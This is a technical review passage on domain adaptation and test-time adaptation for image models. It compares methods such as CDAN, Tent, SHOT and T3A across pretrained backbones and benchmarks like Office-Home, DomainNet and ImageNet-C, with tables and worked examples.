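Newer experiments have not shown that pretraining consistently beats classical adaptation. In *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a backbone on source and target images using both a contrastive loss and a DANN-style domain classifier, then froze it and trained a classifier on the source labels. With a randomly initialized ResNet, their method beat ERM in all six transfers on Office-31, averaging 24.7% compared with 15.3%, but DANN averaged about 29%. On Office-Home, their method did worse than ERM in all six transfers they tested, averaging 7.4% compared with 9.7%.

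These scores are too low to show much about how a practical system would perform, and Office-31 has only 4,110 images to learn features from. Jiao and colleagues also did not test the contrastive loss, the domain classifier and the freezing separately, so the cause of the losses on Office-Home is unclear.

Other researchers continue the self-supervised training of a large backbone on images from a new field. *DIET-CP* (2025) did this with DINOv2 and then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features. The F1 score rose from 49.3 to 64.3 on images of galaxies, but fell from 43.5 to 38.5 on aircraft and from 73.5 to 65.3 on food. The extra training helped on images unlike the ordinary photographs in DINOv2's original training data and hurt performance on more familiar ones. The experiment had no separate source and target domains.

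Khanna, Irgau and colleagues (2024), in *ExPLoRA*, also continued DINOv2's training, but updated only a small part of the network. They tested the model on the validation data of Camelyon17 and iWildCam. With a linear classifier on frozen features, the continued training raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.4% on Camelyon17 but lowered it from 66.0% to 63.0% on iWildCam. With light fine-tuning of the backbone, it raised accuracy on iWildCam from 67.1% to 68.1%. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the original training data already contained many pictures of animals. For iWildCam, they continued the training on images from the labeled source cameras because this worked better than using unlabeled images from the extra cameras.

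## How much does adaptation add to a strongly pretrained model?

Even if a newer, strongly pretrained backbone without adaptation beats an older one with it, adaptation could still help the newer one just as much. Suppose an old backbone scores 60% alone and 70% with adaptation, and a new one scores 75% alone. Adaptation might still raise the new one to 85%, the same 10-point gain.

### New backbones without adaptation, old backbones with it

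In 2022, Kim and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-XL, a large convolutional network, on Office-Home's ordinary photographs and tested it on the other three styles. It averaged 83.5%. The best published adaptation method for ResNet-50 had reached 72.8% using unlabeled target images. On DomainNet, ConvNeXt-XL averaged 45.3% after training on photographs alone. The best adapted ResNet-101 averaged 44.8%, although it had labels from all five non-target styles as well as unlabeled target images.

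These models differ in more than adaptation. ConvNeXt-XL is far larger than ResNet-50 and was pretrained on the 14.1 million images of ImageNet-22K instead of the usual 1.2 million. Kim and colleagues also compared unadapted networks of about ResNet-50's size, all pretrained on the same 1.2 million images. On Office-Home, ResNet-50 averaged 64.1% and three newer designs averaged 64.7% to 67.5%, so none would have beaten the best adapted ResNet-50. Most of ConvNeXt-XL's lead therefore came from its size and pretraining data.

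On some transfers, a newer model without adaptation does at least as well as an older one with it. UDA-Bench (Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared ResNet-50 with a small Swin, a vision transformer of similar size pretrained on the same images. On DomainNet's transfer from photographs to clip art, Swin reached 55.5% without adaptation, compared with 54.5% for the best adapted ResNet-50. Jiao and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference over six DomainNet transfers, where an unadapted ViT-B averaged 44.2% and a ResNet adapted with CDAN averaged 44.1%.

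In semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel, older adapted models can still outperform large pretrained networks that haven't been adapted. *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained six such networks on scenes from a computer game and tested them on Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the total area they cover, averaged over 19 classes. The best unadapted network scored 71.9. MIC, an adaptation method from 2023, had reached 75.9 with a smaller network.

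### Does a better backbone leave less to gain?

Kalluri and colleagues found that the best method's improvement in adapting from photographs to clip art fell from 20% of the source-only score with ResNet-50 to 7% with Swin. This percentage shrinks as the source-only score rises, even if adaptation adds the same number of points. The table therefore converts their percentages into approximate points and into the share of the source-only model's errors that adaptation removed.

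| Transfer and backbone | Source-only accuracy (%) | Gain as % of baseline | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to clip art, ResNet-50 | 44.9 | 20% | 9.0 | 16% |
| Photographs to clip art, Swin | 55.5 | 7% | 3.9 | 9% |
| Art to product pictures, ResNet-50 | 53.3 | 18% | 9.6 | 21% |
| Art to product pictures, Swin | 72.6 | 8% | 5.8 | 21% |

On clip art, adaptation added less to Swin than to the other backbone by every measure. On product pictures, it added fewer points to Swin but removed the same share of errors from both backbones.

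UDA-Bench runs all methods in one code base to avoid the differences between published ones. For example, MDD's code uses a deeper classifier, CDAN's averages predictions over ten crops of each test image, and AdaMatch's augments the source images more strongly. Any of these choices can change accuracy even without adaptation.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Kalluri and colleagues used accuracy on the target test set to decide when to stop training, and they kept each method's original settings, which were mostly chosen for ResNet-50 and could put newer backbones at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues found that the best settings for CDAN and MCC on one Office-Home transfer were the same for small and large networks, so the choice of settings probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

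Kim and colleagues also ran five adaptation methods on ConvNeXt-XL itself. Besides DANN, CDAN and MCC, they used AFN, which trains the backbone to produce larger feature values, and MDD, which estimates the distance between domains from disagreements between classifiers. The bird task uses photographs of 200 species as the source and paintings as the target.

| Target accuracy with ConvNeXt-XL (%) | Office-Home | Birds | DomainNet | iWildCam |
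|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 83.5 | 71.9 | 45.3 | 81.5 |
| DANN | 86.7 | 80.4 | 48.8 | 66.2 |
| CDAN | 89.5 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 82.5 |
| AFN | 85.5 | 77.7 | 46.7 | 79.7 |
| MDD | 86.4 | 78.8 | 42.8 | 82.5 |
| MCC | 88.9 | 78.8 | 45.6 | 79.8 |

CDAN's gains are substantial on the three benchmarks where the style changes. On Office-Home it gains 6.0 points, which is similar to the 5.6-point difference between the retrained ResNet-50 baseline and CDAN's published ResNet-50 score, although those two scores come from different training recipes. CDAN also did better on average than the newer AFN, MDD and MCC, so a ranking of methods based on ResNet-50 may not hold for a newer backbone.

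All five methods appear to have improved accuracy on Office-Home's clip art, although Kim and colleagues write that every method hurt it. Two of their tables give the source-only scores for art and clip art in opposite order. Their other results fit the order in which clip art is the harder target, with a source-only score of 74.0% for ConvNeXt-XL, and all five methods beat that score.

On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, negative transfer occurred even with strong backbones. DANN lowered Swin-L's score from 81.4% to 68.4%, and ConvNeXt-XL's by more. The largest gain for either backbone was 1 point. The unlabeled images came from 32 cameras and the test images from 48 others, so the methods never trained on images from the test cameras.

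Jiao and colleagues also report a large gain for a pretrained ResNet, whose accuracy rose from 36.5% to 51.4% with CDAN on the transfer from photographs to clip art, but their baseline is low. ResNet-50 reached 44.9% on this transfer in UDA-Bench and 46.6% in the experiments of Kim and colleagues. Against those baselines, CDAN would lead by only 5 to 7 points, although the test splits differ. Jiao and colleagues' own method lowered a pretrained ViT-B's average accuracy over six DomainNet transfers from 44.2% to 37.1%. The extra training on unlabeled images may have erased useful features from the original pretraining.

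### How much unlabeled data do the methods use?

If adaptation adds little to a good backbone, UDA-Bench suggests that more target images won't help much. In most of its tests, using only a quarter of the unlabeled images lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. When adapting from paintings to photographs, accuracy stopped rising after 10 to 15% of the images. This held for several families of methods and for newer backbones.

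Adding source labels helped much more than adding unlabeled target images. From photographs to clip art, using all the source labels instead of half raised target accuracy by an average of about 9 points, while doubling the unlabeled target images raised it by less than half a point.

Kalluri and colleagues suggest that the training objectives cause accuracy to stop rising. DANN and CDAN learn from a domain classifier, whose accuracy also stopped improving at about a quarter of the data. More data shrinks only the sampling-error term in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, so accuracy can stop rising once that term is small. Kalluri and colleagues nonetheless see a conflict between the plateau and the bound.

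### CLIP on Office-Home and VisDA

Recent work on image classification often starts from CLIP, which can name objects without training on the task. It compares an image with sentences such as "a photo of a clock" and picks the class whose sentence fits best. *Unified Modality Separation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts CLIP without changing its pretrained weights. Its method, UniMoS++, splits each image feature into two parts. It compares one part with the class descriptions and passes the other to an ordinary classifier trained on source labels and target pseudo-labels. It then combines the two predictions.

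Adaptation raised average accuracy on Office-Home from 71.8% to 78.0% with CLIP's ResNet-50 and from 82.4% to 86.8% with its ViT-B. On VisDA, it raised average accuracy from 84.4% to 88.1% with ResNet-101. The Office-Home gain was smaller in percentage points with the stronger ViT-B, but adaptation removed a slightly larger share of its errors, 25% compared with 22% for ResNet-50.

These gains overstate the value of unlabeled images, because adaptation also used source labels, which the unadapted CLIP did not have. A fair baseline would be CLIP trained on the source labels. The type of source made little difference. With ViT-B, accuracy on clip art was 74.6% with labels from art, 73.6% with labels from product pictures and 74.5% with labels from photographs, compared with 67.8% for unadapted CLIP. Still, labels from any of these sources could account for part of the improvement.

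### Object detection with DINOv2

In *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025) compared adapted and unadapted versions of the same backbone. They trained detectors on Cityscapes and tested them on daytime images from BDD100k, another driving dataset with different cameras and locations. They measured performance by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, names them correctly and raises fewer false alarms.

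They tested two sources of pseudo-labels. In Mean Teacher, the labels come from a running average of the model being trained. In their own method, DINO Teacher, they come from a detector built on the largest DINOv2 network, which has 1.1 billion parameters. This detector trains only on source labels, with its backbone frozen. DINO Teacher also trains the smaller model to produce features like those of a frozen DINOv2 network.

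| Mean average precision on BDD100k | Source-only | Mean Teacher | DINO Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 47.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 37.9 | 42.7 | 52.5 |
| ViT-S | 43.9 | 47.1 | 53.9 |

Mean Teacher is the better test of what unlabeled images add, because it doesn't involve a larger model. It gained only 1.0 point on VGG16, the weakest backbone, and more on the other two. Since self-training depends on a good starting model, a better backbone can make adaptation more useful.

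DINO Teacher's gains come from both the target images and the knowledge of a much larger model. Without adaptation, the large detector scored 51.1 on the target, more than the adapted VGG16 but less than the adapted ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ViT-S has only 21 million parameters, which matters for robots and cars that may not have room for the large network. With VGG16, a model trained on target labels scored 54.4, so DINO Teacher's relative gain was about 74%, compared with 4% for Mean Teacher.

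Lavoie and colleagues compared an adapted ResNet-50 with the large unadapted detector on ACDC, which has separate sets for fog, night, rain and snow, each with only 400 training images. The adapted model scored higher in fog and snow, but 3.0 points lower at night and 8.3 points lower in rain.

### Segmentation with six large backbones

Adaptation improved all six networks that Wei and colleagues trained on computer-game scenes. They froze the pretrained weights and trained a segmentation head and a small set of extra parameters, first on the source labels and then on both domains.

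| Score on Cityscapes | Source-only | Adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Large | 62.4 | 72.0 | 9.6 |
| EVA02-Large | 67.8 | 76.7 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2-Large | 70.7 | 76.9 | 6.2 |
| InternVL (6 billion parameters) | 71.0 | 77.0 | 6.0 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 71.9 | 77.0 | 5.1 |
| Radio-Giant | 71.9 | 78.2 | 6.3 |

The two weakest backbones gained the most, but even the strongest gained at least 5 points. The unlabeled street photographs produced only part of this improvement, because the adaptation stage also uses SAM, a separate pretrained model that outlines objects without naming them. When Wei and colleagues removed the component that learns from SAM, the adapted DINOv2-Large scored 71.8, only 1.1 points above the source-only model. The score was similar, 71.6, when they kept that component but stopped training on images that mix source and target scenes, so SAM was not sufficient on its own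 either.

The adaptation stage also samples rare classes more often, which requires only source labels. This may explain part of the improvement on trucks and trains, which together account for about a third of DINOv2-Large's gain. A source-only model with the same sampling would have been a fairer baseline.

Adaptation added little when Wei and colleagues trained models on Cityscapes and tested them on ACDC. They report 77.6 without adaptation and 77.7 for the adapted DINOv2-Large, but don't name the backbone of the unadapted model. The best adapted score for any backbone was 78.4, which is 0.8 points above the unadapted score. The difference was this small even though they argue that ACDC's conditions (fog, night, rain and snow) are underrepresented in pretraining data, which might give adaptation more room to help.

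### Had the backbones already seen the target styles?

Web images used for pretraining probably include many drawings and paintings, perhaps even some from the sites that supplied the benchmarks. If so, "source-only" describes only the last stage of a model's training. Kim and colleagues used public pretrained models, so they could not control the pretraining data.

Some of Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the images a model saw in pretraining matter. Without adaptation, a ViT-B from ALBEF, whose pretraining included captioned web images, averaged 50.3% on DomainNet, compared with 43.3% for a larger ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-22K. The difference was 10 points on sketches. However, ALBEF's pretraining seriously hurt accuracy on bird paintings, so varied web images do not help with every target. In their plots of features before any fine-tuning, Office-Home's photographs and clip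 art were clearly separate for ResNet-50 but overlapped for ConvNeXt-XL and Swin-L.

Exposure can't explain everything, since Swin beat ResNet-50 by more than 10 points on clip art in UDA-Bench even though both had been pretrained on the same images. Kalluri and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the images, pretraining ResNet-50 on a million labeled images from ImageNet, Places (scenes) or iNaturalist (species). They first removed scenes and bird species that overlapped with the later tasks. The table shows accuracy before and after adaptation with MemSAC, which trains for consistent predictions on similar source and target images.

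| Pretraining images | Photographs to clip art | Bird photographs to drawings | American to Asian scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.5 → 50.8 | 50.2 → 62.9 | 34.6 → 33.0 |
| Places | 35.1 → 41.9 | 40.8 → 54.2 | 42.0 → 40.2 |
| iNaturalist | 33.8 → 38.7 | 58.8 → 67.3 | 31.5 → 30.0 |

Pretraining worked best on images with the most relevant subject. Although iNaturalist consists of photographs, pretraining on it raised source-only accuracy on bird drawings by 8.6 points over ImageNet. A backbone can therefore do better on a new style by learning more about the objects, even without pretraining on that style.

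Better-matched pretraining did not consistently reduce the gain from adaptation. On bird drawings, the gain from MemSAC, an adaptation method, fell from 12.7 points with ImageNet pretraining to 8.6 with iNaturalist, the better match. On clip art, the gain was largest with ImageNet, the best match. On Asian scenes, adaptation lowered accuracy by about 1.5 to 2 points regardless of the pretraining data, while switching from ImageNet to Places raised it by 7.4. A developer facing a similar shift would gain more from a suitable backbone than from adaptation.

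*PAS* (Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester, 2026) estimates how well a backbone matches the target without using target labels. It computes the center of each source class in the pretrained features, then measures the distance from each target image to the nearest center, d₁, and to the second nearest, d₂. The score is the average of (d₂ − d₁)/d₂ over the target images. For example, an image 0.3 from the "clock" center and 0.5 from the next one contributes 0.4, while an image equally far from its two nearest centers contributes 0.

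Across four benchmarks, the score correlated strongly with the published accuracy of adapted models, so it can help a developer choose a backbone or a source domain before adaptation. However, the score can still be high when target images lie close to the wrong class, and it estimates final accuracy without separating out the gain from adaptation.

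## How does test-time adaptation work, and why does it do well on corrupted images?

The training-time methods finish adapting before anyone uses the model, and most need the labeled source data. Test-time adaptation needs only the trained model and the unlabeled inputs that arrive during use. A trained model can also be much easier to send than its training data. For VisDA, *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) lists the trained network at 173 megabytes and the source images at 7,885 megabytes.

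Test-time adaptation differs from the similarly named test-time scaling, which spends more computation on each answer, for example on longer reasoning, and usually leaves the model unchanged. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate ways to improve results during use, though some systems combine them.

### How long do the changes last?

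Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, distinguish three arrangements:

- Batch adaptation: the program adjusts the model to one batch, makes its predictions, and goes back to the original model for the next batch.
- Online adaptation: the program keeps its changes, so each batch builds on the ones before.
- Whole-domain adaptation: the program collects all the target inputs, trains on them several times, and only then makes predictions.

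Online adaptation can use information from many batches, but errors from earlier batches also carry over to later ones. A developer can limit these errors by restoring the original model whenever a new domain begins, such as when a hospital replaces its scanner. In continual adaptation, as Maharana and colleagues define it, the program never resets the model and receives no signal that the domain has changed.

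Some methods also change source training. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) adds a second task to it, in which the network predicts whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The two tasks share the early layers of the network. When a test image arrives, the program makes randomly altered copies of it and updates the shared layers so that the network predicts their rotation better. It then classifies the image with the updated layers and discards the update, although an online version keeps it.

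Fully test-time methods work on a model already trained in the ordinary way. They can also be much faster than test-time training. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) timed several methods on 50,000 images with the same processor. Test-time training took 3,600 seconds, and Tent, a fully test-time method, took 110.

These differences make published results hard to compare. In *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, Su, Xu and Jia (2022) recommend comparing methods only if they match in whether they pass over the test data once or several times and in whether they change the original training.

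### Recomputing the normalization statistics

The simplest fully test-time method needs no training at all. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each feature x:

x̂ = (x − μ)/σ, output = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned numbers. The network computes μ and σ from the current batch during training, but at test time it normally uses averages saved from the source data. Batch normalization adaptation replaces these averages with the mean and standard deviation of the test batch.

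Suppose a feature equals 8 in half of the source images and 12 in the other half. Its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 2, so the normalized values are −1 and 1, and later layers learn to tell the two groups apart by the sign. A new camera then takes brighter pictures, which raises the feature by 5 in every image, to 13 and 17. Normalizing with the saved source statistics gives 1.5 and 3.5, so both groups have a positive sign and later layers treat them alike. Normalizing with the test batch's own mean of 15 and standard deviation of 2 gives −1 and 1 again, which removes the effect of the brightness change.

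Dividing by σ would likewise remove the effect of a loss of contrast that halves the feature's spread. The correction is exact only when the shift moves or stretches a feature by the same amount in every image.

A small batch gives unreliable statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore combine the saved mean μ_S with the mean μ_T of the n test images:

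μ = N/(N + n) × μ_S + n/(N + n) × μ_T

They combine the variances in the same way. The saved statistics count as much as N images. With N = 16 and a batch of 32, the mean in the brightness example would be (16 × 10 + 32 × 15)/48 ≈ 13.3, which removes two thirds of the shift. In the same month, *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) independently proposed recomputing the statistics.

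### Tent: making predictions more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, recompute the statistics and then also train γ and β. Since there are no labels, the loss is the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. Entropy is 0 for a fully certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. Wang and colleagues chose it because more confident predictions were more often correct in their tests, and because stronger corruption raised entropy.

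For a small example, take a detector with a single normalized feature and the score γx̂ + β. The probability of tumor is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Let γ = 1 and β = 0.5, and let a batch contain two patches with x̂ = 1 and x̂ = −1:

1. The scores are 1.5 and −0.5, so the tumor probabilities are 82% and 38%. The average entropy is 0.57.
2. Entropy falls at a rate of 0.17 as γ increases and 0.05 as β increases.
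3. With a step size of 1, γ rises to 1.17 and β to 0.55.
4. The tumor probabilities are now 85% and 35%, and the average entropy is 0.54.

Both predictions are now more confident. The boundary, where the score is 0, has moved from x̂ = −0.50 to −0.47, away from the patch that was closest to it. A later patch with x̂ = −0.48 would now count as normal instead of tumor. As with pseudo-labels, this improves accuracy only if the boundary moves into a real gap between the classes.

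Real step sizes are far smaller (0.00025 on ImageNet). Tent updates only the γ and β of each normalization layer, which together make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, updating all the parameters never improved on the unadapted model. To save time, Tent makes its predictions for a batch before the update, so each update affects only later batches.

Recomputing the statistics brought the features of corrupted images closer to those of clean images. Tent moved them further from the features of clean images, but closer to those of a model trained with the target labels.

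### SHOT, T3A and SAR

Minimizing entropy alone can fail because a model that confidently assigns every image to one class has an entropy of 0. SHOT, the method of Liang and colleagues, minimizes the entropy of each individual prediction while maximizing the entropy of the average prediction, which rewards variety across classes. InstaPBM combines the same two terms but rewards variety only up to a threshold. SHOT has no threshold, so it pushes the model toward equal class proportions, which the target data may not have.

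SHOT freezes the classifier and trains the backbone so that target features fit the classes learned from the source. It also trains on pseudo-labels. To assign them, it computes the center of each class in the target features, weighting every image by its predicted probability of belonging to that class, and labels each image by the nearest center. This can correctly label an image that the classifier narrowly misclassifies. SHOT needs the whole target set and several passes over it, so it suits a fixed collection better than a stream.

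*Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) introduced T3A, which leaves the backbone unchanged and uses no gradients. A standard classifier stores one list of weights per class and picks the class whose weights best match the image's features. T3A adds each test image's features to a set for its predicted class, drops the images whose predictions have the highest entropy, and replaces each class's original weights with the average of its set, called a prototype.

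Suppose class A has weights (1, 0) and class B has weights (0, 1). T3A adds two images with features (0.8, 0.6) to A's set, which moves A's prototype to (0.87, 0.40). The next image has features (0.70, 0.71). The original classifier scores it 0.70 for A and 0.71 for B, so T3A adds it to B's set, which moves B's prototype to (0.35, 0.86). But the updated prototypes give scores of 0.89 for A and 0.85 for B, so T3A predicts A.

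SAR, from Niu and colleagues, is a more cautious version of Tent. It was built for networks that normalize each image separately, where there are no batch statistics to recompute, and it adds three safeguards:

- It skips images whose entropy exceeds 0.4 × ln 1000 ≈ 2.76 on a 1,000-class task. An image whose probability is spread evenly over 15 classes passes, and one spread over 16 does not.
- It looks for settings where small changes in the parameters barely affect entropy. To do this, it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. A misleading image then does less harm.
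- It restores the original parameters if average entropy becomes suspiciously low, a sign that the model may be assigning everything to one class.

These safeguards add little running time. SAR took 115 seconds in the timing test, 5 more than Tent. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR by adding penalties on the features.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on artificially damaged photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The corruptions are three types of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five levels of severity, so every image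 has 75 damaged versions. CIFAR-10-C does the same to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

The source model trains only on clean images. In the standard test, the program adapts to one corruption at one severity. The images arrive in random order, and both collections have the same number of images in each class, so each batch contains a fairly even mix of classes.

Many papers report the mean corruption error (mCE), which is a network's error on each corruption divided by AlexNet's, averaged over all corruptions. An mCE of 100 means the network does as badly as AlexNet on average, not that it misclassifies 100% of images.

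### How much does the error fall?

The original papers report large gains. Schneider and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 misclassified 60.8% of images without adaptation and 49.3% with recomputed statistics, averaged over all corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C. Wang and colleagues measured error rates of 49.9% with recomputed statistics and 44.0% with Tent. The same type of network misclassifies 23.9% of clean images, so Tent recovers a little under half of the accuracy lost to corruption.

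On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, error fell from 40.8% to 17.3% with recomputed statistics and to 14.3% with Tent. On this shift, recomputing the statistics alone worked slightly better than DANN, which trained adversarially on the source and target images together and reached 18.3%.

In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested 13 methods under one protocol at the highest corruption severity. Normalization here means recomputing the statistics. Like SAR, EATA skips uncertain images, but it also penalizes large changes to important parameters.

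| Error at severity 5 (%) | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 81.8 | 43.5 |
| T3A | 81.9 | 38.8 |
| Normalization | 68.3 | 21.0 |
| Tent | 56.2 | 20.2 |
| SHOT (several passes) | 54.9 | 19.2 |
| SAR | 54.1 | 18.0 |
| EATA | 51.7 | 18.5 |

Recomputing the statistics accounts for nearly all of Tent's gain on CIFAR-10-C and about half of it on ImageNet-C. T3A doesn't help on ImageNet-C, probably because it changes only the classifier, while the corruption distorts the features the classifier receives. Yu and colleagues chose each method's settings on Gaussian noise, which is one of the 15 corruptions in the average, so the scores may be slightly optimistic.

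Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C is about 6 points higher in Yu and colleagues' results than in the original paper by Wang and colleagues. The two groups used different networks. Wang and colleagues also adapted to all the test images before making the predictions they scored, whereas Yu and colleagues scored each batch as it arrived.

Test-time adaptation still helps newer networks. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models*, Han, Park and colleagues (2025) adapted a ViT-B to the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C one after another, at the highest severity and without resetting the network in between. Their method, AWS, cut the error from 55.8% to 39.4%. It trains the network to give similar features to images that share likely classes, keeps those features close to the original ones, and exchanges predictions between the network and a copy whose backbone stays frozen. On CIFAR-10-C,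 AWS had an error of 10.8%.

Han and colleagues also found that confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy for backbones pretrained without labels and given a simple classifier based on class averages. These models were wrong more often at the same level of entropy, and minimizing entropy did not improve them.

Very large pretraining sets can remove the benefit of recomputing statistics. Schneider and colleagues tested a large ResNeXt-101 network with two kinds of pretraining. With ImageNet alone, recomputing the statistics lowered the mCE from 66.6 to 56.7. With pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram images, it lowered the mCE only from 51.7 to 51.6, and in an even larger version of the network it raised the mCE from 45.7 to 47.3.

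### Why corruptions are a favorable case

A corruption filter changes every image in much the same way. Fog lowers contrast whether the image shows a dog or a truck, so much of its effect on the network is a shared shift in the means and variances of the features. Batch normalization can undo this shift. Schneider and colleagues found that the further a corruption moved these statistics, the higher the error tended to be. That such a simple correction works also suggests that the damaged images still contain the features the network relies on.

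Recomputing the mean and variance helps much less when the images don't share the same corruption. In a control experiment, Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, and the new statistics lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, compared with a fall of 11.5 points when each corruption came separately. Both tests used the same kinds of images and corruptions, but no single mean and variance fitted a mixed batch.

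Corrupting an image also leaves its label unchanged. A noisy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and the proportion of dogs in the dataset stays the same. ImageNet-C is therefore close to pure covariate shift, without the changes in class proportions and in the objects themselves that hurt adaptation on GeoNet.

Balanced classes matter for normalization as well as for SHOT's diversity term. In the brightness example, suppose three of four images belong to the high group, with values of 17, 17, 17 and 13. The batch mean is 16 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so the high images are normalized to 0.58 and the low one to −1.73, instead of 1 and −1 as in a balanced batch. The new statistics remove the brightness change, but the imbalance introduces another error. The standard test largely avoids this error because its batches are shuffled and balanced.

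Some real shifts partly resemble this test. Schneider and colleagues give as examples dirt on a factory camera and a sandstorm around a self-driving car, which affect many consecutive images in the same way. A hospital's new scanner also changes every slide similarly, but a batch of slides may not have the same share of tumors as the training data.

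## Does test-time adaptation help on natural shifts and realistic data streams?

The large gains of test-time methods on corrupted images usually shrink when the images change in less uniform ways. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, tested about ten methods on both kinds of shift. Tent removed a quarter of the errors on ImageNet-C, lowering the error rate from 82.4% to 61.9%, but only 4% of the errors on Office-Home, where the rate fell from 39.2% to 37.6%. It made the model worse on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected in much the same way as CIFAR-10's test images.

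### The same methods on both kinds of shift

Yu and colleagues (2023) compared methods on Office-Home and a 126-class version of DomainNet, as well as on corruptions. The table shows how many points of accuracy each method gained or lost relative to the source-only model.

| Change in accuracy (points) | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | DomainNet | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | +22.6 | +13.5 | +2.3 | −0.5 |
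| T3A | +4.7 | −0.1 | +4.6 | +4.0 |
| NRC (several passes) | +25.6 | +14.0 | +9.1 | +9.8 |
| AdaContrast (several passes) | +27.7 | +9.3 | +12.5 | +7.8 |

Recomputing the normalization statistics helps little on the two style benchmarks. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because a shift in style barely changes the means and variances of the features. Tent, EATA and SAR all use the recomputed statistics, so they share this weakness. T3A does not rely on them and was the best online method on both benchmarks.

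NRC trains the model to give similar predictions to images with similar features, and AdaContrast combines pseudo-labels with a contrastive loss. Their gains show that unlabeled images can help a trained model adapt to a new style without source data. But both methods adapt on the whole target domain, so they don't suit a user who needs an answer as each image arrives. Yu and colleagues chose the settings using labels from one transfer per dataset, such as art to clip art, which a developer without target labels could not do.

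### Tuning on Office-Home without labels

Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, tested how much of the benefit remains without tuning on target labels. They adapted the model to one batch at a time and restored it after each. For each method, they tried ten settings and picked one either by its true target accuracy or by one of 12 criteria that need no labels. In the results below, the source-only model was also an option, so a good criterion could have led them to choose no adaptation.

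| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 70.6 | 57.0 |
| Tent, chosen with target labels | 84.8 | 57.2 |
| SHOT, chosen with target labels | 86.2 | 60.2 |
| Tent, best label-free criterion | 84.2 | 55.9 |
| SHOT, best label-free criterion | 78.4 | 35.6 |

On Office-Home, the best-tuned method gained only 3.2 points, or 2.1 when the source-only model was not among the options. Every criterion that didn't use target labels led to settings that did worse on average than no adaptation. Choosing the model with the lowest entropy gave Tent an accuracy of 2.4%, close to the 1.5% expected from guessing among 65 classes. This criterion favors models that have collapsed to predicting a single class.

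Tent was easy to tune on CIFAR-10-C, where most of the criteria came within about a point of the best possible choice. A developer who tested a tuning procedure on corrupted images would therefore overestimate how safe it is. The Office-Home test may understate what online adaptation can do, though, because each method had only one batch to learn from.

Online adaptation is also harder to tune because each update changes the model that handles every later batch, so a learning rate that works well at first can cause damage later. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found this dependence between batches to be a major obstacle to choosing settings. They also found that the benefit of adaptation varied greatly with the quality and properties of the starting model, so a result for one network may not hold for another.

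No tested method could handle every type of shift, even under the most favorable tuning. None solved ColoredMNIST, a set of digits whose color predicts the label in the training data but misleads the model in the target data. However, T3A and test-time training both improved accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, so adaptation can sometimes help when the data contain spurious features.

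### CLIP on ImageNet-V2, A, R and Sketch

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests more than 20 methods in one code base, using CLIP's ViT-B and four natural variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set, ImageNet-A contains photographs that an earlier network got wrong, ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch has sketches. The table also gives averages over ten other tasks, such as naming flowers, aircraft or types of land in satellite images.

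| Average accuracy (%) | Natural variants | Ten other tasks | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| TPT | 59.9 | 65.0 | 25.6 |
| TPS | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| ZERO | 60.9 | 64.1 | 23.0 |
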